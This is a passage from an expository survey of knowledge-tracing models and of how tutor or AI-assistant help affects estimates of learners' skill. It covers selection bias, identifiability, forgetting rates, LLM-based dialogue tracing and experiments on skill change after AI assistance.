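Guessing is common even without help, presumably because children can sound out words they haven't learned and the recogniser accepts some misreadings. With help, a child who doesn't know a word almost always gets it right, but the probability of learning it barely changes. Over a thousand attempts at unknown words, help would produce 289 additional correct readings and 5 additional learned words. Both effects were statistically reliable, but nearly all of the effect of help was scaffolding. Chang and colleagues don't dismiss scaffolding, since a child who stays stuck will stop using the tutor.

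The same numbers determine how much a success raises the estimate of a child's knowledge. Suppose the estimated probability that a child knows a word is 0.50, and the child reads it correctly without help. The probability of knowing the word and reading it correctly is 0.50 × 0.942 = 0.471. The probability of not knowing it and reading it correctly is 0.50 × 0.655 = 0.328. The estimate rises to 0.471 / 0.799, or 0.59. With help, the two probabilities are 0.496 and 0.472, and the estimate rises only to 0.51. Seven or eight assisted successes provide as much evidence as one unaided success. A failure lowers the estimate to about 0.14 with or without help, because help makes mistakes rarer in about the same proportion for children who know the word and children who don't.

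After each attempt, the model also adds the chance that the child has just learned the word. After twenty assisted successes, the evidence alone would raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.73, while the learning step alone would raise it to 0.92. So when almost all the recorded work is assisted, the estimate depends mainly on the assumed learning rate, and a wrong rate is hard to correct from the data.

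The Help model predicted slightly worse than the plain model on children whose data it had not been trained on, with an AUC of 0.612 against 0.615. It did slightly better on the training data, 0.654 against 0.652, which is the usual sign of overfitting. With about 3,000 words, it had some 24,000 parameters to estimate, twice as many as the plain model. Chang and colleagues suggest estimating a single scaffolding effect and a single teaching effect for all words. They still preferred the Help model because the plain model cannot separate the two effects. That is a fair argument as long as the estimated effects are right.

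### Why helped students do worse

Two years later, in a follow-up, Beck, Chang and colleagues (2008) evaluated the Reading Tutor's help in three ways. The first was to assemble experiment-like comparisons from the tutor's data. The second was learning decomposition, a regression method that fits a learning curve and estimates how much each type of practice contributes to it. With both methods, they found that help hurt. With the third, the Bayesian model, they found that help improved both the current attempt and long-term learning, and they judged this method the strongest of the three.

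Selection can produce this kind of conflict, since children get help with words they cannot read. The Help model estimates that, before the first attempt, children knew 66 percent of the words they read without help and only 28 percent of the words they got help with. If they met the same words again after that attempt, this time all without help, the model predicts that they would read about 85 percent of the previously unhelped words correctly and 75 percent of the previously helped ones. Comparing those two scores directly would suggest that help lowered performance by ten percentage points. In the model, help raised the score on the helped words by a tenth of a point, from 75.2 to 75.3 percent.

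The Bayesian model reduces this bias by allowing for what the child knew at the start, but only for the first encounter with a word. On later encounters it takes help as given, so a request does not by itself lower the estimate of what the child already knew. Yet a child who asks about the same word for the fifth time has probably not learned it. Ignoring that could distort the learning rate for helped attempts, and a modest error could reverse a difference of 0.005. The Bayesian result is more plausible, but the evidence that the Reading Tutor's help taught children anything is weak.

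The same reversal appeared in ASSISTments when students could open a web page that explained the skill they were practising. In *ASSISTments + Web pages = WEBsistments*, Beck, Gong and Heffernan (2012) report that students who opened a page on one problem did worse on the next. They then looked only at students who had got the first problem wrong and adjusted for difficulty. The average gain was 0.50 with a page and 0.40 without. A regression that also counted each student's earlier right and wrong answers again favoured the pages. But students chose whether to open a page, and more motivated students may be more likely to open one, which would make the pages look better than they are. Selection can therefore bias the result in either direction.

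More elaborate adjustments do not necessarily settle the matter either. Sales and Pane (2018), in *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology*, analysed a trial that randomly assigned schools to use a Cognitive Tutor for algebra. The trial did not randomise hints, and Sales and Pane note that any measure of hint use is also a measure of ability. They tried to limit this problem by counting only problems on which a student had made an error or asked for a hint. Hints appeared to do harm when they matched frequent hint users with similar students who used fewer hints, and also when they estimated how much of the tutor's benefit came through hints. A third method, which used the control schools to estimate how much different types of student gained from the tutor, suggested that frequent hint users may have gained more. These results need not contradict each other,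 because students who ask for many hints could benefit most from the tutor for other reasons, but an assistant's designers would have drawn different conclusions depending on which analysis they ran.

Random assignment removes the selection bias. In *Which Help Helps?* (Mostow, Beck and Heiner, 2004), the Reading Tutor chose the type of help at random whenever it gave help on a word, and the study measured how the child did on the next encounter with that word. This allows a fair comparison between types of help, but not between help and no help. Methods that had disagreed about help can also agree when the comparison is cleaner. *A case study empirical comparison of three methods to evaluate tutorial behaviors* (Zhang, Mostow and Beck, 2008) compared two activities. In one, the child read aloud with the tutor's help, and in the other, the tutor read and the child spotted its mistakes. Randomised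 trials, learning decomposition and knowledge tracing gave qualitatively the same answer.

Sao Pedro, Baker and Gobert (2013) combined partial randomisation with a simpler version of the Help model in *Incorporating Scaffolding and Tutor Context into Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*. Their 299 eighth-grade students ran simulated experiments on melting ice and falling balls. In a randomly chosen group, students who collected data badly during the melting-ice activities received advice from a cartoon dinosaur. The estimated probability of learning to design a controlled experiment was 0.638 after advice and 0.190 without it. For learning to test a stated hypothesis, it was 0.823 after advice and 0.158 without it. These teaching effects are far larger than the Reading Tutor's, but they aren't purely experimental. Within the randomly chosen group, only students who were doing badly received advice,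 and an attempt that triggered advice counted as a failure.

The extended model also predicted individual students' performance better than plain tracing, with an average AUC of 0.685 versus 0.635 for the first skill and 0.656 versus 0.613 for the second. Sao Pedro and colleagues let help change only the learning rate, and they think having fewer parameters may explain why their model improved accuracy when the earlier one did not. They could leave out the scaffolding effect because they used only the work each student did before getting any advice in an activity, and students did another task before their next attempt. When an assistant's help goes straight into the finished work, there is no such gap between the help and the work being measured.

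### Prediction under past help and under different help

Adak and colleagues think an estimate of the learner's state should be judged by whether it changes what the tutor does. But once the tutor acts differently, the model is predicting under conditions that differ from those it was trained on.

Suppose an assistant has always given hints to strong programmers and complete fixes to weak ones. When they later work alone, 85 percent of the strong programmers succeed and 30 percent of the weak ones do. A tracer trained on these records learns that hints precede success and fixes precede failure. Its predictions for new users are accurate as long as the assistant keeps assigning help the same way. If the assistant switches to hints for everyone because hints appear to work better, the weak programmers' later success rate might rise to 40 percent, or fall to 25 percent if they can't use the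 hints. The records can't be used to tell which would happen, since no weak programmer ever received a hint, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help. The assistant would have to give similar users different kinds of help, choosing at random when several kinds would be acceptable, and track how they later do alone.

Causal methods inside a knowledge tracer can separate help's immediate effect from its lasting effect only if they model past help as a cause. *Disentangled Knowledge Tracing for Alleviating Cognitive Bias* (2025) draws a causal graph of conventional knowledge tracing and finds that a student's mix of past questions can raise or lower predictions regardless of the question at hand. It corrects for this with a counterfactual calculation. This correction is useful, but it concerns which questions a student has seen, and a record of past help would need a separate correction.

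A model that predicts final test scores accurately isn't necessarily a good model of teaching. Mao, Lin and Chi, in *Deep Learning vs. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, used data from a physics tutor and a probability tutor that at each step either asked the student for the next step or told the student what it was. Their Intervention-BKT model has separate learn, forget, guess and slip values for asking and telling. Plain Bayesian knowledge tracing, which doesn't separate the two, still predicted final test scores better. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error was 0.147 in physics and 0.162 in probability, compared with 0.177 and 0.168 for Intervention-BKT. An earlier study by members of the same group had favoured Intervention-BKT.

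One reason may be that final scores depended heavily on where students started. In physics, scores before and after training correlated at 0.76, so a model could predict final scores well by identifying the strong students and ignoring how anyone was taught. A neural network was best at predicting how much students improved. An assistant that chooses between kinds of help needs to predict the improvement each kind would cause, which is harder than predicting either the final score or the improvement under existing teaching.

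### The amount of help as evidence

Later models use requests for help as evidence, which gives them more detail than a right-or-wrong mark. Wang and Heffernan built an Assistance Model from the work of 200 ASSISTments students aged 12 to 14. It is a table of twelve percentages that gives the chance of answering the next question correctly, depending on how many hints and attempts the last one took. Students who had needed one attempt and no hints got the next question right 74 percent of the time. The figure was 39 percent for students who had seen all the hints and then entered the answer in one attempt. It was 48 percent for those who had seen all the hints but made two to five attempts, perhaps because they had tried to work out the answer between hints.

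On its own, the table predicted worse than knowledge tracing. Combining the two raised the AUC from 0.733 to 0.737, a small but reliable gain. The table treats hints as a sign of low skill and does not model whether they teach. For a general-purpose assistant, asking for help is a doubtful sign of low skill, because an expert in a hurry may ask for as much help as a beginner. How far a request should lower the skill estimate has to depend on why the person made it, and that reason may vary between requests from the same person.

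### Learning and forgetting rates for each kind of help

Chang and colleagues treated help in the Reading Tutor as a single yes-or-no variable, which they regarded as a limit of their software. A model of an AI assistant's help needs separate values for at least a question, a hint, an explained solution and a finished fix. Ranking these by how much they reveal would not be enough. Sales and Pane cite an analysis by Goldin and colleagues in which the first two hints on a problem lowered later performance on average, while the final hint raised it. A final hint that gives the whole solution can serve as a worked example.

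Whether the student or the system initiates a hint may also matter. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of American studies, found a significant effect for hints that students request and none for hints that the system triggers. But the logic tutor's unsolicited hints did help, so a hint's timing and quality probably matter too.

If a stands for the kind of help, the assistant would use guess and slip values for that kind when it interprets a result, and then update the estimate as follows:

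L(next) = L′(1 − Fₐ) + (1 − L′)Tₐ

Here Tₐ and Fₐ are the learning and forgetting probabilities from earlier, but for help of kind a. The Reading Tutor's model set forgetting to zero, so it could not represent help that lowers a student's skill. Intervention-BKT's equations include a forgetting rate for each kind of instruction, but Mao and colleagues also set these rates to zero in practice.

Suppose, again with invented values, that the programmer has an 80 percent chance of knowing how to repair lost updates. When she gets a finished fix each week, she has a 2 percent weekly chance of learning the skill if she lacks it. If the model ignores forgetting, it predicts that her chance of having the skill will rise to 87 percent after twenty weeks of fixes. If it includes a 3 percent weekly chance of losing the skill, it predicts a fall to 54 percent. If she gets hints instead, with a 20 percent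 weekly chance of learning and a 1 percent chance of forgetting, the prediction is 95 percent. The forgetting rate is higher with fixes because each one replaces practice that would have kept the skill up, not because it erases what she knows. The rate should therefore also depend on how long she has gone without practice.

If each of five kinds of help, counting no help as one, has its own learn, forget, guess and slip values, the model needs 21 parameters for each skill. The Reading Tutor's model already overfitted with eight. Sharing the effects of help across skills, as Chang and colleagues suggested, would greatly reduce the number, but it requires assuming that a hint about locks teaches as effectively as a hint about loops.

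The rates also cannot be estimated from assisted results alone. With the Reading Tutor's values, a child who knows a word reads it correctly 99 percent of the time with help, and a child who doesn't know it 94 percent of the time. Without help, the figures are 94 and 66 percent. Learning the word raises the success rate by about 5 percentage points with help and 29 without it, so most of the evidence about an assistant's teaching would have to come from occasions when the user works without it.

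## Estimating skill from conversations, assisted work and unaided checks

The tracers described so far start from a list of answers, each marked right or wrong and attached to a skill, which a conversation doesn't provide. Suppose the programmer writes, "I put a lock around the save function, but users still overwrite each other's changes." An experienced colleague would conclude that she has recognised the collision and knows what a lock is for, but has probably missed that the code must take the lock before it reads the record. A tracer can't use her sentence until a person or a program has turned it into a mark for each skill involved.

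### Turning a dialogue into marks

In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) treated a mathematics tutoring dialogue as a series of small tests, in which the tutor's turn poses a question and the student's next turn answers it. The language model GPT-4o tagged each exchange with knowledge components from the Common Core, a set of American school standards, and labelled the student's reply as correct or incorrect. Knowledge tracing models trained on these labels then estimated the student's knowledge at every turn.

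A student may also fail because a question was hard, which marks alone don't show. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, therefore estimate difficulty as well, in three steps:

1. They give a language model the problem and the dialogue so far, and ask for one word on the student's ability, GOOD or BAD. They then take the difference between the scores that the model assigns to the two words as the ability θ.
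2. They add the tutor's next question and do the same with HARD and EASY, which gives the difficulty d.
3. They multiply the gap θ − d by a fitted number α, which sets how much the gap matters, and put the result into the logistic formula of item response theory to get the chance of a right answer.

Training adjusts the language model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so that these probabilities match the marks.

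Estimating difficulty separately is useful for assisted work because a hint makes the tutor's next question easier. The model can then attribute a right answer to lower difficulty (d) instead of higher ability (θ). With α at 1 and θ at 0, a hint that lowers d from 1 to −1 raises the chance of a right answer from 27 to 73 percent without changing the estimate of ability. The Help model's separate guess and slip values serve a similar purpose.

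Huang and colleagues tested their model on two data sets. One contains real conversations from Eedi, an online mathematics platform, with 1,573 dialogues for training and 393 for testing. The other, MathDial, has 2,235 and 588 dialogues in which paid crowd workers tutored students simulated by GPT-3.5. The comparison included LLMKT, the text-reading tracer from Scarlatos and colleagues' study, and five neural tracers that see only labels and marks. The table shows two of those five:

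| Model | Eedi accuracy | Eedi AUC | MathDial accuracy | MathDial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing (labels only) | 60.2% | 0.547 | 59.8% | 0.631 |
| simpleKT (labels only) | 61.6% | 0.562 | 58.9% | 0.619 |
| LLMKT (reads the text) | 64.2% | 0.649 | 68.6% | 0.760 |
| Difficulty-aware model (reads the text) | 64.3% | 0.653 | 68.8% | 0.766 |

Using the text clearly improved predictions, while modelling difficulty added less than 0.01 AUC. Even the best model is weak with real students, and the better figures come from simulated students, who may be easier to predict. A language model also supplied the marks in both data sets, so the scores partly measure how well one model predicts another's marking.

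The ability estimates are also hard to check. In one Eedi dialogue, a student gave four wrong answers and one right one, and the student's estimated ability rose from 0.224 to 0.628. Huang and colleagues interpret this rise as gradual learning under the tutor's guidance. It may be, but a model could also produce the same rise because students tend to do better later in a dialogue. A test after the dialogue would help distinguish between these explanations.

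Neither study follows a student from one dialogue to the next. Scarlatos and colleagues knew of no large open set of tutoring dialogues that would allow it. This is a serious gap for an assistant, because the changes in skill that matter take weeks or months.

### Asking a language model for the estimate

Language models did poorly in one test of a simpler method, which drops the tracer, shows a model the user's history and asks what the user can do. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 500 students from ASSISTments. The models saw the full text of earlier questions and what the student had written, and predicted whether the student would get a particular new question right. Their predictions were correct 52.3 to 56.2 percent of the time, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.56. Always predicting success would have scored 51.3 percent, the share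 of answers in the test sample that were right. Histories of 400 answers gave no better predictions than histories of 50.

The models also too often predicted that an answer would be right. Llama 3.3, the most extreme, correctly predicted 85.4 percent of the right answers but only 12.6 percent of the wrong ones. An assistant with this bias would rarely detect that someone was losing a skill.

Hooshyar and colleagues compared deep knowledge tracing with Llama 3, again the 8-billion-parameter version, on older ASSISTments data. Deep knowledge tracing reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the language model when simply prompted and 0.77 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while deep knowledge tracing trained in under a minute. The researchers also checked whether each estimate rose after a right answer and fell after a wrong one. The prompted model's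 estimates moved the wrong way 50 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's 45 percent and deep knowledge tracing's 41 percent, so the estimates from deep knowledge tracing were not very dependable either. The comparison was a little unfair to the language model, which was given problem numbers and skill names but no question text. However, Worden and colleagues' models had the text and still predicted poorly.

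Newer models have overtaken all of these, so neither study shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Until someone runs the same tests on them, it is safer to use a language model to interpret what the user wrote and a separate tracer to maintain the skill estimate. Hooshyar and colleagues recommend this kind of combination.

### Everyday work has no syllabus

The ASSISTments questions came with a list of 462 skills from a school curriculum, but nobody has such a list for everything people bring to an assistant. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) used language models to estimate people's knowledge from their messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It kept the task manageable by limiting skills to single terms, such as the names of technologies. According to the paper, a flat list of terms misses how skills relate to one another and how knowledge changes over time.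 Such a list could also mislead, since a programmer may mention locks often because she keeps having trouble with them.

A language model could propose the skills afresh for each task, but it might call the same skill "locking" in March and "synchronisation" in May, which would split the evidence for that skill between two labels. Consistent labelling is hard even with a fixed list. In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded university students building a small web application with a chatbot's help. Three of the researchers assigned knowledge components to the messages, and after four rounds of practice and discussion they agreed 81 percent of the time.

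Real tasks also mix skills, and a conversation can separate them better than a single mark can. The programmer's message about the save function is evidence that she can recognise a collision but can't yet place a lock, and a failed test of her code would not be evidence of either.

Researchers who estimate expertise from ordinary chat also struggle to find a standard to check their estimates against. *ExPerT* (2026) infers a user's expertise for each query from its wording and how the user types, and compares the result with users' self-ratings. *RecQuest* (2025), which studies conversations about recommendations, treats self-ratings as unreliable and gives participants a knowledge questionnaire instead. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) measures whether a model repeats its judgement when given the same query again. This is only a minimum requirement, because a model that rated everyone as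 intermediate would pass. One version of the *RecQuest* estimator never lowers its estimate. This keeps the estimate steady within a conversation, but over a year it would hide any decline in skill, much as standard Bayesian knowledge tracing does.

Some assistants, such as ChatGPT, can carry saved facts about a user and details of earlier chats into a new conversation. This memory could link a user's conversations to each other, which the tutoring data don't do. But an entry such as "fixed a lost update in May" would be evidence of skill only if it also recorded what help the user had and who wrote the fix.

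### Text the user didn't write, and help she didn't need

A language model that marks only the finished code will give the user credit for the assistant's work. Jin and colleagues therefore recorded edits as well as messages. Their system saved a copy of the code three seconds after each change and made an extra record whenever a single edit added more than two characters, which usually means a paste. The extra record misses answers that a student retypes letter by letter, though their coding scheme counts both retyping and copying as passive use.

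In 44 percent of the resulting 427 stretches of conversation, from 79 students, the student was passive both in asking for help and in using the reply. An assistant would have to discount these stretches when estimating skill. Language models could identify passive requests with an F1 score of 0.81 and passive use of replies with an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. An assistant could therefore label its own logs this way, though with a fair number of mistakes. Its logs would not show help that students got elsewhere. Jin and colleagues had to exclude 11 further students who had copied code from another source, presumably another chatbot.

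Requests for help were also poor evidence of skill. Of the conversations about the core material, 46 percent concerned knowledge that the student had already shown on a test. Students relied on the chatbot in much the same ways whether or not they had that knowledge. Jin and colleagues measured prior knowledge only roughly, with one multiple-choice question per component, and a study of this size could miss a modest difference. Still, if people who have a skill and people who lack it are equally likely to ask for a finished fix, then by Bayes' theorem a request should leave the estimate unchanged.

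### Different skills behind the same results

Even perfectly marked answers may not settle how skilled people are. A parameter is *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. In Bayesian knowledge tracing without forgetting, the share of students who succeed at attempt j, counting the first as 0, is:

P(right at attempt j) = 1 − S − A(1 − T)^j, where A = (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)

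Guess G and initial knowledge L₀ enter only through A, as Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, explains. A higher guess rate and a lower level of initial knowledge can therefore produce exactly the same curve. Van de Sande's example has a slip rate of 0.05 and A at 0.416. With a learning rate of 0.10, three pairs of values that fit it look like this:

| Guess | Know the skill at the start | Succeed at first attempt | Succeed at sixth attempt | Know the skill at sixth attempt | Succeed at second attempt after succeeding at first |
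|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1% | 53% | 70% | 42% | 58% |
| 0.30 | 36% | 53% | 70% | 62% | 74% |
| 0.00 | 56% | 53% | 70% | 74% | 95% |

The three rows cannot be told apart by average success alone. In the first row, almost nobody starts with the skill but people guess well, while in the last, more than half start with it and nobody guesses.

The final column shows how to tell them apart. If nobody can guess the right answer, a right answer proves that the student has the skill, and the next answer will be right 95 percent of the time. If nearly everyone is guessing, one right answer is little help in predicting the next. Van de Sande shows that the ambiguity disappears when the model uses each student's own sequence of right and wrong answers. Doroudi and Brunskill later proved that the standard model is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters. The best-fitting values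 can still be misleading, because real learning may not follow the model.

Individual sequences don't help when the programmer pastes in finished fixes. These fixes work 95 percent of the time whether or not she has the skill, so G is 0.95, S is 0.05 and 1 − S − G is zero, which makes A zero for any L₀. The model predicts 95 percent success at every attempt, whether she began as a beginner or an expert and however fast she is learning or forgetting, so even a million such repairs couldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

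### Why ordinary logs don't reveal forgetting

Rates of learning and forgetting raise a similar problem. Suppose people in one group have a 30 percent chance of gaining a skill each week and a 10 percent chance of losing it, while in another group the chances are 3 and 1 percent. If both groups practise steadily for long enough, 75 percent of each will have the skill. After ten weeks with no practice, the share falls to 26 percent in the first group and 68 percent in the second. Telling the groups apart by their averages therefore requires data from a break in practice.

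Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, work out what kind of practice schedule is enough to determine such rates. Their model covers several skills. Each grows with practice and fades without it, and practising one can improve another. For two skills, they prove that a schedule determines every parameter if it contains a rest from both skills and, for each skill, a period of practising it alone at two or more intensities. The rest isolates forgetting, and the varied intensity separates how well a person responds to practice from how much practice there was. In noise-free simulations with such a schedule, they recovered the parameters to the limit of the computer's precision.

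They then fitted the model to the ordinary logs of 25,000 students on Junyi, an online learning platform. The estimated forgetting rates of its 39 topics correlated at 0.83 with how difficult the topics were, which looks like a discovery that people forget hard topics faster. Several checks undermined it:

- When they shuffled each student's answers into random order, which removes any trace of forgetting, the correlation barely changed.
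- When they gave all topics a single forgetting rate, the model predicted answers just as accurately.
- When they simulated answers on the students' real timetable, with the same true rate for every topic, the fitted rates still correlated with difficulty at 0.72.

So the numbers labelled as forgetting rates mostly reflected which topics students got wrong. Students did forget, with accuracy falling from 75 percent after gaps of less than an hour to 59 percent after gaps of more than 30 days. But only 2.4 percent of the answers came a day or more after the previous one, too few to have much effect on those numbers.

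A designed schedule doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of forgetting either. The exact recovery assumed that an observer could see mastery directly, continuously and without error. When Kostanian and Beklaryan simulated right and wrong answers under a designed schedule, they couldn't recover the rates of forgetting at all with their first settings. They then picked settings that made forgetting easier to see, and the estimated rates correlated with the true ones at 0.40 after allowing for difficulty. The estimates ranged only from 0.044 to 0.073, while the true rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.2. To measure one person's rate of forgetting for one skill, an assistant would need far more evidence than it is likely to get, so it would have to rely mostly on other people's data.

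An assistant's logs can run for years and contain longer breaks from practice than a tutor's, but they usually don't show what the programmer can do after a break. A break is usually a period when the assistant fixes her bugs, and it also fixes the next bug that could have tested her unaided skill.

### What an unaided check adds

An assistant therefore needs some tasks in which success depends on the user's own skill. It might hold back its fix for a lost update and ask the programmer to find the fault first, or offer her a short exercise on a copy of the code. Work she does alone is useful too, but it overstates her skill if she keeps the easy bugs and hands over the hard ones. The Reading Tutor's data showed the same kind of selection. So the assistant should choose when to propose a check, preferably partly at random, and regardless of whether she seems likely to pass.

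Timing affects what a check measures. A check an hour after a hint shows whether the user can still apply it, while a check after two months of receiving finished fixes shows whether the skill has lasted. Checks before and after a long break come closest to the rest period in Kostanian and Beklaryan's schedule.

A check is also practice, because a user who works out the answer may learn or refresh the skill. Frequent checks would therefore partly prevent the decline they were meant to detect. This is good for the user, but the tracer has to apply its learning step after a check, as it does after any other attempt. Results from people who are often checked also may not hold for people who aren't.

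### Choosing the most informative task

With many skills to follow, an assistant can afford to check only a few. Salomons, Akdere and Scassellati (2021), in *BKT-POMDP*, designed a system that chooses the task expected to reduce uncertainty the most. It stores a probability b for each skill and measures how far that probability is from complete uncertainty:

D(b) = b ln(b / 0.5) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b) / 0.5)

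D is 0 when b is 0.5 and rises to about 0.69 as b approaches 0 or 1. For each available task, the system uses Bayesian knowledge tracing to calculate how likely each possible result is and how it would change the probabilities. It then averages the increase in D over the results, adds up these averages across the skills involved, and picks the task with the largest total.

Suppose guesses and slips each have a 10 percent chance. If the programmer has an even chance of knowing which lock to use, an unaided check moves that probability to 0.90 or 0.10, and either result raises D by 0.37. If the assistant is already 95 percent sure that she can recognise a collision, checking that skill raises D by only 0.08 on average. A task that tests two uncertain skills, with a separate mark for each, raises it by 0.74. Help lowers the gain. With a hint, using the earlier success rates of 90 percent with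 the skill and 40 percent without it, the lock task raises D by 0.15. With a pasted fix, the task doesn't raise D at all.

Solving this partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) exactly would require considering every combination of known and unknown skills, which is more than a million combinations for 20 skills. Salomons and colleagues assume that skills are independent, so that 20 probabilities are enough, and their published formula accounts for only one task ahead. They initially assume that the user learns nothing during the checks, but later add a version that allows for learning.

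In simulations with 20 skills and 200 possible tasks, the system identified users' skills faster than random selection or a rule that picked the least recently tested skills. It did almost as well as an ideal policy that knew the user's true skills from the start. A second experiment used data from 23 people, who each built 12 electronic circuits from snap-together parts, and replayed the results with the tasks each policy would have picked. The 14 skills included choosing the right part, putting it in the right place and turning it the right way round. After three tasks, the system's estimates were significantly closer to the truth than those of random selection. After five and seven tasks the difference was no longer significant, perhaps because every policy was working through the same small set of 12 tasks. The experiment also based the "truth" on those 12 tasks, counting a person as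 having a skill if they applied it correctly at least 70 percent of the time.

The method depends on conditions that would be hard for an assistant to meet. An observer could see separately whether someone had picked the right circuit part and whether it faced the right way, but a failed bug fix gives only one result for several skills. The system also needs the guess and slip rates of every task, which an assistant won't have for an exercise it has just made up. Language models may be bad at estimating these rates. When Worden and colleagues asked four models which of two questions better separates strong students from weak ones, the models chose correctly between 31 and 47 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

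### What checks cost the user

In the circuit experiment, twelve tasks were not enough to settle the estimates of 14 skills, which Salomons and colleagues attribute partly to a high rate of lucky guesses, 28 percent on average. A working programmer uses far more than 14 skills. If each check takes her fifteen extra minutes, checking one skill every month would take three hours a year, and checking forty would take 120 hours. An assistant could check only the skills she would need if it were unavailable or wrong, and Salomons and colleagues' formula allows for this by giving some skills more weight than others. The assistant could also use a shorter check, such as asking her to locate the fault before she sees the fix. That might take two minutes, but it would test whether she can find a collision, not whether she can repair one.

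Besides taking the user's time, a check on live work delays the repair, and a wrong answer could do damage if it reached a running system, so urgent or risky tasks are poor times for a check. The user also has to agree to be checked, since she came for a working program. If she agrees reluctantly, she may rush, and the assistant would then mistake low effort for low skill. She may also put the question to another chatbot, as some of Jin and colleagues' students apparently did, and the assistant would then treat assisted work as its best evidence of what she can do alone.

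## Measured changes in skill after AI assistance

A transition model needs a learning rate and a forgetting rate for each kind of help, and an assistant's ordinary logs contain little evidence of either. Better evidence comes from studies in which people worked with AI and then had to work without it. In most of these studies, people who had used AI did worse alone than people who had not. A lower score can have three causes, only two of which belong in the transition model.

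### Skill lost, skill not gained, and less effort

Suppose an assistant has fixed the programmer's lost updates for six months, and she then fails to fix one alone. She may have lost the skill during that time. This is deskilling, which the model represents with the forgetting probability F. Or she may never have had the skill and missed the practice that would have taught her, in which case the learning probability T was low while she was getting finished fixes. Or she may still have the skill but give up after five minutes because she has become used to getting an answer in ten seconds. In that case her skill has not changed, and the transition model should not change the estimate.

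Low effort belongs in the observation model. Let e be the probability that she makes a serious attempt, and assume that she fails whenever she doesn't. Her chance of success is then:

P(right) = e[L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

In an invented example, the probability that a user has a skill, L, is 0.80, and the guess and slip probabilities are both 0.10. She succeeds 74 percent of the time if she always tries, and 59 percent if she tries four times in five. A model without e, the probability that she tries, would count the difference as lower skill and reduce L to about 0.6. The assistant might then start teaching her something she already knows.

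To show that people have lost skill, a study has to test them before and after they use AI and find a decline that similar people without AI do not share. People who failed to gain skill improve less than a comparison group. To rule out low effort as the explanation, a study needs either a separate measure of effort, such as how often people skip a task, or a second test after any temporary impatience has worn off.

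### Logic puzzles with cheap and costly help

Wu, Belem and colleagues fitted a model of hidden ability to data from people who solved logic puzzles before, during and after access to AI (*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 2026). Each puzzle asked for the correct order of six objects, given five clues that allowed only one arrangement. Participants had two attempts at each puzzle. After the first they learned how many objects were in the right place, and at the end they saw the solution. Some objects also had markings that tended to go with particular positions, a pattern people could learn with practice.

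Wu and colleagues recruited 150 people, assigned them at random to no AI, cheap AI or costly AI, and kept 124 after excluding those who were inattentive or whose data were unreliable. The first phase took about 8 minutes and offered no help. In the second, which lasted 20 minutes, the two AI groups could ask for help. The third repeated the conditions of the first. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents in the first two phases, and each request for help cost 0.1 point in the cheap condition and 0.18 in the costly one. The "AI" was a simulation that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. It made no mistakes and gave no explanations, so its help was closer to part of a finished solution than to a hint.

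The main measure was the average number of correctly placed objects divided by the average time per puzzle:

| Condition | People | Requests per person | Gain from first to last phase (correct objects per minute) | Seconds per puzzle in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | – | 1.95 | 92 |
| Costly AI | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Cheap AI | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 |

People improved less when AI help was cheaper, as one would expect if help replaces practice, but the evidence for this ordering is weak. The difference in gains between cheap AI and no AI was significant only on a one-sided test at the 10 percent level, and on the usual two-sided test its p-value would be about 0.2. The evidence for a difference in requests was not much stronger. The groups differed more clearly in how long they took in the last phase. People who had had cheap AI were as accurate as the others but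 took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without AI. They evidently kept trying, so their slower work looks more like a result of missed practice than of giving up.

All three groups improved, and few participants started with much skill at these puzzles. The experiment can therefore show whether people missed out on gaining skill, but it is a poor test of whether AI makes them lose skill they already have. It also confirms that people's results with AI overstate what they can do alone. Wu and colleagues predicted everyone's performance in the last phase from their performance in the middle phase. On average, the predictions were 0.22 objects per minute too high for people who had used AI and 0.15 too low for people who hadn't.

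### The latent ability model

The model gives each person a starting ability θ₁, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across people. Accuracy A₁ and the logarithm of response time R₁ are noisy signs of it:

A₁ ~ N(μ_A + θ₁, σ_A)

R₁ ~ N(μ_R − θ₁, σ_R)

N(m, s) stands for a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The minus sign in the second line means that more able people tend to be faster. The change in ability, δ, then depends on where the person started and on how much they worked alone in the middle phase:

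δ ~ N(α₀ + α_θ θ₁ + α_solo Solo, σ_δ)

θ₃ = θ₁ + δ

Accuracy and time depend on θ₃ in the last phase in the same way that they depend on θ₁ earlier. Solo is the *solo share*, the fraction of the time on a puzzle that passed before the first request for help, averaged over puzzles. A puzzle with no request counts as 1.

The lines for accuracy and time are an observation model, and the lines for δ and θ₃ are a transition model. Because δ can be negative, the model can represent a decline in skill, which standard Bayesian knowledge tracing cannot. Only unaided work counts as a measurement of ability, and the assisted middle phase enters the model only through how the person behaved.

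Wu and colleagues standardised the measures, so each coefficient gives the effect of one standard deviation:

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| α₀: change for an average person | 0.668 | 0.485 to 0.851 |
| α_θ: effect of starting ability | −0.531 | −0.756 to −0.307 |
| α_solo: effect of solo share | 0.125 | 0.002 to 0.246 |

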